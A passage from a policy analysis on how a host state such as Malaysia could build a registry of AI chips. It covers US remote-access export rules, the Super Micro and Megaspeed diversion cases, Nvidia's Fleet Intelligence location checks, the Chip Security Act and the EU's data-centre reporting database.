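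It might avoid needing a licence under an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which companies design and use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products or content. TikTok's video feed depends on a system of that general kind. But ByteDance also develops AI models that generate text and video, which the exception does not cover, and the same H100s can do both jobs. The operator would have to rely on the customer's description or on patterns in the telemetry to tell which job the chips are doing. Katten also notes that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, so operators can't be sure that the exception is available.

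The operator's conflict of interest is a practical problem here because Oracle would both supply the customer record and earn the rent. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 800 chips in the example would bring in about $14 million a year. An operator could lose that income by classing the tenant as restricted, which gives it a reason to accept a doubtful explanation. Investors can also react to a customer's identity. YTL Power, the Malaysian company that holds the YTL group's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed.

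Operators also have a legal reason to stay silent. BIS now maintains that chips have needed a licence since October 2023 if a Chinese company was their exclusive or main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and many operators presumably relied on the older advice that renting was allowed. But an operator that gave a Malaysian regulator an honest list of its past customers could now be handing over evidence against itself. Nothing public shows that Oracle is in this position.

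Operators also have reasons to be truthful. BIS threatens those who continue without a licence with "future export restrictions", and losing access to new Nvidia chips would hurt a cloud company far more than losing one tenant's rent. Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to supply some customer information and to limit their Chinese business to 49%. For an American company like Oracle, lying to the US government would be especially dangerous. Malaysia has much less leverage because its law does not yet require operators to disclose their customers.

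The conflict probably matters least for plain facts. A regulator can compare an account holder's name with contracts, invoices and bank payments, and an operator that misreported the name would have to falsify all of them. The conflict matters more when the operator has to judge, for example, whether a Chinese investor really controls a customer or whether a workload counts as recommending videos. A host state should therefore collect the underlying documents along with the operator's conclusions, so that someone with no stake in the rent can reach a different view.

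### What reaches the Malaysian government

The customer checks go to suppliers, and the monthly reports go to BIS. The filing for recommender systems also goes to BIS and has to include the customer, the computing power and the checks carried out. None of the law firms' summaries mentions sending a copy to the host state.

The Straits Times reported that Johari wanted Washington's list of chip buyers so that officials could create records in a public registry and see whether equipment later left the country. Even a complete list of importers would not have shown who rents the chips. His ministry had not yet officially notified operators of the American rule because it was waiting for Washington to clarify it. He planned to inform all 117 approved projects afterwards.

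Malaysia could still be punished for evasion it can't detect. BIS says it will look for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export-control system. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the new restrictions would cut the country's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

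Malaysia's planned disclosure law may help. The items Johari first listed did not include customers, but he later said the ministry would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the law. He did not explain what operators would have to hand over. Royce Tan, the analyst who had defended the ministry's lack of data, proposed a secure and confidential channel, which would address some of the operators' objections about customer privacy.

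The simplest requirement would be for operators to give the ministry the same customer-check file they prepare for their chip suppliers, along with the serial numbers of the machines each customer uses. Providing the file should take little extra work, since the American rule already pushes operators to compile it. But Malaysia would need to put the duty in its own statute. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, partly because BIS had earlier supported a bill to grant it such powers, which Congress has not passed. If a court struck down the customer checks, suppliers might stop asking for them, and a ministry that relied on American law would lose its source of customer information.

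## Manufacturers' checks: Super Micro, Megaspeed and Nvidia's location software

A host state that doubts an operator's records could compare them with those of the equipment's manufacturer. A manufacturer knows which machines it sold and to whom, and some manufacturers visit customers to check that the machines are still there. But manufacturers earn money from every sale, and in one US criminal case the defendants allegedly prepared a warehouse to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors.

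### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men over the sale of servers built by Super Micro, an American company that assembles machines around Nvidia's chips. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder who sat on the board and ran business development; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the charges.

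Prosecutors allege that the men directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to buy servers that were meant for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The group allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of them between late April and mid-May 2025. Nobody involved had a US licence to send the servers to China.

Super Micro's compliance team had two chances to detect the alleged diversion of servers to China. Before a sale, it relied on documents that named Company-1 as the end user, which prosecutors say were false. In August 2025, Super Micro also audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. According to the indictment, the defendants had placed thousands of non-working replicas at the storage sites, and the real servers were already in China. They allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a later inspection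 by the US Commerce Department. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the result.

Judging by the prosecutors' account, the company's audit relied on paperwork and on equipment looking right and being in the right place. The warehouse would not necessarily have seemed suspicious, since new servers often wait weeks for a data centre to be ready. But a replica cannot start up or report a chip's electronic identifier, so an auditor who picked a few machines and switched them on would probably have discovered the substitution.

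The host state could have made the same mistake with a registry. If it had copied Company-1's stock list and compared it with Super Micro's sales records, the two would presumably have matched, because the sales records were based on what Company-1 had told Super Micro.

Prosecutors claim that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). This also put the compliance team in an awkward position, because it had to question a very valuable account that one of the company's own directors had allegedly arranged.

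After Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor in 2024, a new board member examined 11 export transactions that the accounting firm had noted. She reported no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. The alleged scheme was under way for part of that year, but it is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, so she may have reviewed only other sales.

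Liaw resigned from his posts the day after his arrest and has pleaded not guilty. Chang was a fugitive when the indictment was unsealed. The claims against both men remain allegations. A broker had pleaded guilty by October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which began two internal reviews and whose chief executive describes it as a victim.

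### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose subsidiary rented space in Malaysian data centres, was a major Nvidia customer. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), citing Reuters, reports an allegation, not proved in court, that a former Megaspeed executive helped send at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

Nvidia said in 2025 that it had made its own inquiries and had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips, but US officials continued to investigate. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months examining Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's legal team contacted the department. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Some lawmakers criticised the Commerce Department for not acting sooner, but it said it had followed proper procedure.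 The transfer could also have an innocent explanation, since the Justice Department brings criminal charges.

Infobae, citing NBC News, reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to China. The company said on 12 November 2026 that it complied with export-control law and would cooperate with the American authorities. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive controlled US goods. The listing is an administrative decision and does not settle whether Megaspeed committed a crime.

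Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that no foreign government had asked for an investigation of the Malaysian subsidiary. If that was correct, a host state can learn very late that a foreign government suspects a company operating on its territory.

Nvidia's finding and the American suspicions may also concern different things. An inspection can show that chips are in their racks on a particular day, but not whether someone moved them later or whether a Chinese company rents them from abroad, which the remote-access rule now restricts. A registry that recorded "checked by Nvidia" would also need to record the date, the site and the serial numbers the inspector saw.

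Nvidia has played down the scale of chip diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By early December 2026 he had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China, according to headlines in CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). A spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", The Vanguard USA reports. That figure excludes diversion that the authorities have not discovered or not yet brought to court, so it is hard to use as an estimate of all smuggling.

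On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using paperwork that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español. A Malaysian registry built from such paperwork could have included servers that were never meant to stay in the country.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors chips while they run. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described the location feature, before its release, as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia presented the wider service as a way for data-centre operators to track the health and inventory of their chips, so export control is partly an added use of a maintenance tool.

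CafeF, drawing on the technology site The Register, describes most of the process:

1. The operator installs a software agent on its servers.
2. The agent collects readings from each chip, including its power draw, temperature, hardware condition and configuration, along with the delay on the network connection.
3. The readings receive a digital signature that relies on a certificate Nvidia builds into each data-centre chip during manufacture.
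4. The agent sends the signed readings to Nvidia's verification server, which can check the signature and identify the chip.
5. Nvidia uses the communication delay to estimate where the chip is.

The signature is the most useful part for a registry. It works like the signatures that can protect an access log, except that the signing key is in the chip itself. Someone who copied a serial number onto another machine still couldn't produce a valid signature, so the process would catch replicas like those described in the Super Micro indictment, provided that the inspector insisted on a reading from every machine.

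The software would help less with completeness, because the operator installs the agent and Nvidia receives readings only from machines that have it. Nvidia could look for missing chips by comparing the enrolled chips with its own production and sales records. A host state could do the same only if Nvidia shared those records.

Nvidia's location check may also not work on older chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia expected to introduce the feature on its Blackwell generation and was exploring support for the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. A country with many H100s (Hopper) or A100s (Ampere) would need to know whether the check works on them.

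Reports also differ on what Nvidia receives. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says the system does not automatically send the equipment's coordinates to Nvidia. CafeF reports that the signed readings, which include the network delay, do go to Nvidia's server. Both could be accurate, because a delay is not the same as coordinates and Nvidia may calculate a location only when it carries out a check.

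### Who has to use it and who sees the results

At first Nvidia let its customers choose whether to enrol. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia cloud partners, a status that gives them preferential access to scarce chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol too.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers only "some" overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement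 or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia has considerable leverage over neoclouds because their business depends on getting its newest chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a hardware company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if this helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new American controls, taken together, would burden honest customers who had already passed background checks.

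Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It has not published the number of chips that the requirement will cover, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of them the tool already monitors. If neoclouds outside the United States have 500,000 Nvidia chips, the tool could cover at most about a fifth of them. If they have 2 million, the limit is about a twentieth. Both shares would be lower if many of the monitored chips belong to American companies. For comparison, Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped by then.

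The announced requirement does not appear to cover hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, though they may use the tool voluntarily and Nvidia could extend the requirement later. For now, the new checks could apply mostly to smaller companies in a host state whose largest data centres belong to American hyperscalers. Google's TPU chips would also need a different system, because Fleet Intelligence works only with Nvidia's hardware.

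The intended government user is the Commerce Department. CBS News describes the tool as verifying chips and their locations for the department's audits, and TechRadar mentions inspections by BIS. None of the published accounts mentions access for host states. Chips at a neocloud in Malaysia might therefore report to Nvidia, and American inspectors could use the results, without the Malaysian government receiving any of the data.

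A host state can act without waiting for Nvidia to change this. Nvidia markets the tool to operators as a way to see their own chips, so a statute could require each operator to regularly export its fleet data to the regulator. Because an operator could alter the export, the regulator should ask for the original signed readings and a way to check the signatures, or ask Nvidia to confirm the results directly.

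### Locating a chip by delay

A satellite receiver would be of little use inside a data centre, because the signals are too weak to pass through the walls. The alternative is to time a chip's reply to a message from a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The chip replies with proof of its identity, and the longer the reply takes, the farther away the chip could be.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so a chip at a distance of *d* km needs at least *2d/200* milliseconds to reply. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, then:

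*d ≤ 200t ÷ 2 = 100t*

A reply in 2 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most about 200 km from the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and both the chip and the network equipment take time to respond.

The last column lists some of the places where the chip could still be if the server is in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city opposite Singapore.

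| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | Places that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | Southern Johor, Singapore |
| 2 ms | 200 km | All of Singapore, nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Bangkok, the Chinese island of Hainan |

The 2-millisecond reply is very strong evidence that the chip is not in China. Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A cautious inspector might use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, in case part of the connection runs by radio. The chip could then be at most 300 km away, which is still far closer than Hainan.

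The same reply cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore. The centre of Singapore is about 25 km from Johor Bahru, and the nearest part of the island is across a narrow strait. To rule out even the centre, the server would need a reply in less than a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary equipment delays could easily take that long. A second server in Kuala Lumpur would hardly help, because Johor Bahru is about 290 km away from it and central Singapore about 315 km, so their minimum reply times also differ by only a quarter of a millisecond.

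This precision may be enough for the United States, which mainly wants to know whether a chip has gone to China. Malaysia needs more, because its registry has to distinguish chips in its own territory from chips in Singapore. Delay measurements also cannot fill in the registry's "site" field, so an inspector would still need the operator's inventory to find the building, room and rack.

A slow reply is also ambiguous, because a 25-millisecond response could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Johor on a congested network. If the regulator treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling, it would accuse many innocent operators. It would have to measure again, use a closer server or send someone to look.

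Delay is still harder to falsify than a network address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 32 of the advanced B300 model, through unprotected monitoring pages whose addresses appeared to be in China. Lava warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, because traffic from other countries can pass through China, and that the finding did not establish a violation. Relaying a message through another computer can change the apparent address, but it cannot make a distant chip respond faster than light allows. The delay check depends on the chip's secret key staying inside the chip, since anyone else with the key could respond in its place.

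A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no reading. It could be waiting in a warehouse for a building with power, like the chips Microsoft's chief executive described, or it could be under repair or in another country. A registry could mark it "silent since" a certain date and require the operator to explain after, say, 30 days of silence, but only a visit could confirm the explanation. A smuggler can also avoid the check by keeping a chip offline, although the missing reports might attract attention if someone is responsible for noticing them.

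Even a perfectly accurate location would not identify the user, as the three tenants in Johor show. Hoefer (2025) raises the same objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* and also argues that location tracking is unworkable at scale and easy to deceive. His practical doubts look weaker now that Nvidia has built a system and intends to require it.

### Costs and who should run the checks

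*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a software-only version of the delay method was feasible in the near future. It described the method as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement. Related early estimates, reported by Transformer, suggested that the method would also be cheap. Updating the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million, and 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year would add about $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The real cost might be lower, because an early demonstration with H100s used rented Google cloud servers.

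The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It compares the possible checks by whether they can be verified, how accurate and secure they are, and whether inspectors can repeat them.

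CSET prefers delay measurements, with physical inspections when the results are suspicious. It considers delay checks more robust than video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory management tools. They are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows. The low rating for inventory tools is a reason for host states not to rely on operators' asset records alone. But CSET was assessing the tools as a way to verify location, so inventories may still be a reasonable first draft of a registry.

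CSET would also make one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether a chip located in Thailand was supposed to be there or in Malaysia. Location checks therefore need something like a registry, and a national registry could provide the expected locations of chips in its own country.

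To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that receive the reports. Nvidia instead runs the verification server for its own products and customers. Its check is more independent than an operator's own statement, because the operator does not control Nvidia's server. But if a large customer's chips stopped reporting, Nvidia would have to decide whether to raise the alarm about a company that might soon order more.

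Privacy is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports mandatory location checks, argues that they would confirm only a chip's approximate region and not expose the models or data on it. It adds that companies already collect more revealing information about power use and temperature. The argument is persuasive for a simple delay check, but Fleet Intelligence also collects some of that more revealing information. A law could limit the regulator's copy of the data to the chip's identity, the time and the location result.

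Foreign customers may still object to American software that reports on their chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain any. Infobae notes that the proposed US law would let officials learn where a chip is but not disable it. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to propose a stricter system next year in which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before operating.

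### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can withdraw or weaken a rule it made for its own customers. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would legally require some form of location check for exported chips. It would also require chip manufacturers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

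The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for the covered chips, compared with 180 days in the May 2025 version. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but does not have to measure delay. The department could also accept facility inspections or company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

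Which mechanism the department chose would matter more than the passage of the law. If it accepted an operator's signed statement, a host state would gain little beyond what it could already get from the operator's inventory. Inspections could be much better, depending on how they were arranged. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, worries that a company with enough warning could prepare for a visit. The allegations in the Super Micro case support that concern.

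The chip industry has opposed the bill. In a July 2025 letter, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility study before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's private view, telling MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. But a few weeks later Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for the company. The objection may still have some force for other manufacturers, older chips and equipment not connected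 to the internet.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 3 December 2026, although House leaders from both parties had supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues report. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass. His estimate is not specific to the Chip Security Act, and his group campaigns for tighter AI rules.

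If the Act passes, the readings would primarily serve American enforcement. A host state could run its own landmark server for perhaps $25,000 a year, according to an estimate in Transformer. But the chips would have to respond to that server, and the regulator would need a way to check their signatures. Both would require Nvidia's cooperation, which the regulator could try to secure by making the sale or import of AI chips conditional on access to the readings.

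## The European Union's data-centre database

Malaysia is still drafting its disclosure law, but data-centre operators in the European Union have been legally required to report to an official database since 2024. Although the database covers energy and water, not AI chips, it is a useful comparison because operators supply the figures themselves, and the published results show how many complied and how good their figures were.

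### Who reports, and what

Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators must report on every data centre whose IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) supplies the technical rules. Operators file separately for each site, through a national scheme if the country has one and otherwise directly to the Commission. The first filings were due on 15 September 2024. Filings are now due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year.

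A filing gives the data centre's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date, followed by 24 indicators. Most concern electricity, water, cooling and waste heat. A few describe the equipment, including its power demand and the capacity of the servers. The filing does not include chip models or serial numbers. The listed owner owns the data centre but may not own any of the machines inside.

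Server capacity may be a poor substitute for a chip count. It comes from SERT, a standard test of server performance. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) warned before the rules were final that SERT does not capture the performance of accelerators, the class of chips that includes GPUs. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by outside contractors, also suggests that the indicator may miss GPU servers. Operators have to report server capacity only for servers installed after the rules took effect. An operator could therefore truthfully report a small server capacity for a hall with 5,000 AI chips.

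Installed power is a better clue, since an H100 with its share of the server needs about 1 kW. But the figure is an annual average, so a site with 1,000 kW of equipment until the end of November and 3,000 kW in December would report 1,167 kW. Reporting is also slow. Chips installed in January 2025 would first affect a filing due in May 2026. The figure excludes chips in a warehouse, because the definition covers only equipment installed in computer rooms.

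A threshold in kilowatts also becomes less suitable as chips improve. It takes about 750 H100s to reach the limit in the American remote-access rule, and they would need roughly 750 kW, enough to bring a European site into the database. About 200 GB300 chips reach the same limit but would draw only about 400 kW, so a site with only these chips would not have to report.

The database contains almost no information about who uses the machines. For a colocation building, the rules define the operator as the company that manages and sells the space. If Microsoft filled a leased building with its own servers, the filing would name the colocation company. This is probably common, because the largest technology companies are also the biggest customers of Europe's colocation companies, according to SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*. The rules also let colocation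 operators gather figures from their tenants through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism".

### How many sites reported

By June 2025 the contractors (the consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute) had data from 770 sites for the first reporting round. They estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Sites that reported | Share |
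|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| Other 14 countries | 545 | 127 | 23% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Estonia did send something, but only numerical ranges for three sites, which the contractors could not use.

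The 35% cannot be read as a compliance rate because the estimated total includes data centres too small to have a duty to report, and only 608 of the 770 sites that reported were above 500 kW. The contractors found no source for separating large sites from small ones in the total. The total is also uncertain because it draws on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. A count by Eunews (2026) implies nearly 2,800 data centres in the EU, again with no stated size threshold, and puts 270 of them in Italy, where the contractors had 178. New construction could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

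Nobody can calculate a compliance rate, mainly because no member state could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory. The Commission could not identify every operator either, so it relied partly on trade associations to pass on its reminders. The authorities had set up a compulsory register without a list of who had to be in it, so they often could not tell which operators had failed to file.

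The contractors could not identify which data centres were missing, because the Commission gave them anonymised data, with locations only by country, to protect confidentiality. They could compare the number of German filings with the estimated number of German data centres, but could not tell which ones had not filed.

Other causes were more ordinary. Many colocation operators lacked figures for their tenants' machines, and confidentiality clauses sometimes prevented them from passing on the figures they did have. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 respondents rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult.

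Another annual deadline passed in May 2025, but the figure in circulation in April 2026 was still about 770 sites.

### How good the figures were

One of the contractors' tests used full-load hours, the time a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported:

*h = E ÷ P*

Here *E* is the energy used in a year, in kilowatt-hours, and *P* is the installed power in kilowatts. A site that reports 10 million kWh and 1,000 kW has made a mistake, because it would have had to run at full power for 10,000 hours, and a year has only 8,760. Only 68.7% of the entries passed this test.

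The contractors considered 76.8% of the participating sites reliable. That share may be too high, since they flagged 183 sites for their full-load hours alone but only 151 overall. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute said some sites had reported more electricity for their IT equipment than for the whole building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

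A few bad entries can also ruin a total. The average reporting site had 17,075 kW of installed power, while the median site had 1,287 kW. Dividing the average energy use of the IT equipment by the average power gives 905 hours, equivalent to running at full power for about a tenth of the year, which is implausibly low. Some operators probably entered the wrong unit. A chip registry could have the same problem if one company counted servers and another counted chips.

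The Commission's system had no automatic validation, which could have caught many of these errors on entry. The contractors recommended adding it, but their tests compare an operator's figures with one another or with industry norms. An operator could pass them all while leaving out half its equipment and the electricity that equipment used.

### Germany's register

Germany supplied 44% of the sites in the first round. Its own law applies from 300 kW. Its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, commissioned a prototype register with a public dashboard, described in *Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025). The government had earlier promised that a public register would provide the operators' information, according to a document published by the Bundestag, the German parliament.

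The German results in the Commission's assessment are more coherent than the European ones. The average site had 2,931 kW of installed power and used about 10.5 million kWh for its IT equipment, equivalent to a plausible 3,577 hours at full power. Coverage may be lower than 73%, since it would be 60% if Eunews's count of 562 German data centres is right.

Coverage also varied by type of site. An older estimate that the contractors used put the number of "co-hosting" data centres in Germany at 168. At these sites the operator provides the servers as well as the building, as a cloud company does. Only 36 sites reported as this type, compared with 95 of an estimated 158 sites that served a single company. Another 105 German sites were not assigned to a type, so the true share of co-hosting sites that reported may be higher. Still, co-hosting sites had the lowest apparent coverage, and a chip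 registry would depend heavily on them because they are where companies rent out computing power.

The register's future is in dispute. Bitkom (2026), a German trade association, wants the government to abolish the national reporting platform, which it considers a duplicate of the European one.

### How site-level figures became confidential

The directive requires operators to publish information about each site unless a law on trade secrets or confidentiality protects it. In its draft rules of December 2023, the Commission planned to publish only national and EU-wide figures from the database. The draft did not state how authorities should respond to requests for a single site's data.

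DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed a clause on 15 January 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft submitted an identical one. The table compares DIGITALEUROPE's main requests with the final rules.

| Subject | DIGITALEUROPE's request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data on individual sites | The Commission and member states must keep all of it confidential | Almost the same words |
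| Freedom-of-information requests | Treat the data as commercially confidential under two EU access laws | The same words |
| Deletion | Erase site data within two years | Not included |
| Ten indicators, including floor area and data traffic | Remove them | Eight kept |
| Server capacity | Require it, "as a minimum", for new servers | Almost the same words |

The most important sentence, on freedom of information, classes every site's data as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres". This gives officials a ready-made reason to refuse requests for the data. In early 2025 a senior Commission figure emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep it confidential.

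The sentence on server capacity has drawn less attention, but it would do more harm in a chip registry because it lets an operator leave out everything it installed before the rules took effect.

DIGITALEUROPE argued for secrecy because electricity and traffic figures could show attackers which sites are strategically important, and because competitors could work out from rack counts what hardware a cloud company uses and which services it sells. It also worried that competitors and campaign groups would use access-to-information laws to obtain data that companies had supplied in confidence. The security argument is reasonable, and it would be stronger for a register that gave the exact location of thousands of valuable chips.

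Critics object mainly to the breadth of the clause. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argued that authorities should decide case by case what information deserves protection. A site's water use, for example, matters to its neighbours, and disclosing it poses little security risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* adds that rules made under a directive are not supposed to contradict it.

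The Commission could have adopted a narrower rule that kept figures on data storage, processing and traffic secret at site level and released the rest. A draft study for the Commission had already marked those three categories as non-public. In the same submission, DIGITALEUROPE asked as a fallback for guidance, based on that study, on which site-level figures should stay secret. The Commission had also heard from the Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA), which asked it to publish detailed environmental data.

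The Commission maintains that confidentiality was always part of its proposal. An official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission had analysed the many comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

This looks more like very successful lobbying than regulatory capture. Copied wording proves influence, but officials often take technical language from the people who will have to apply it. The Commission also turned down other requests that mattered to the industry. It kept most of the disputed indicators and gave itself and the member states full access to the data. A captured regulator would probably have conceded more. Still, the clause is hard to call a sound compromise because it covers all information about a site, apparently including its name.

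The Commission's private reasoning is more worrying. Sources told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop filing their compulsory reports if it published data for individual sites. A regulator that could reliably find and penalise operators who failed to report would have less to fear. The Commission's dependence on operators' cooperation gave them bargaining power over the rules, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

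AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Bitkom have since used the clause in lobbying Germany to treat site data as a business secret, citing harmonisation with EU law. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause. The Commission's draft of new rules that spring largely kept it, though the Commission also plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres.

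Secrecy also makes it harder to find sites missing from the database. People who live beside a data centre cannot check whether it is listed, so they cannot report an omission. A host state could publish each site's name, operator and municipality and keep chip numbers, serial numbers and floor plans confidential. Under the directive, operators were already expected to make those basic details public.

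### What a smaller agency could copy

Within about a year, the legal duty to report produced filings for 770 sites, each with a named operator and usually a power figure, in countries that had no full list of their data centres. A small agency could copy the definitions, the separate filing for each site and the fixed annual deadline at little cost. It could also improve on the Commission's software by rejecting impossible figures as the operator types them in.

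Following up is harder, because someone has to notice that a filing is missing, contact the operator, judge the excuse and impose a penalty if there is no good one. The Commission left much of this to national authorities, and the results varied widely. Sweden, Italy and Ireland all did badly despite their wealth and experience. Some national laws include penalties for operators that do not report, but the published results do not show how often authorities imposed them.

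In a country with few data centres, a handful of officials could contact every operator. Malaysia's trade ministry also has a list of approved projects, so the day after a filing deadline it could see which approved sites had not filed. It would still need another source, such as the electricity company's records of large connections, to find sites that never sought approval.

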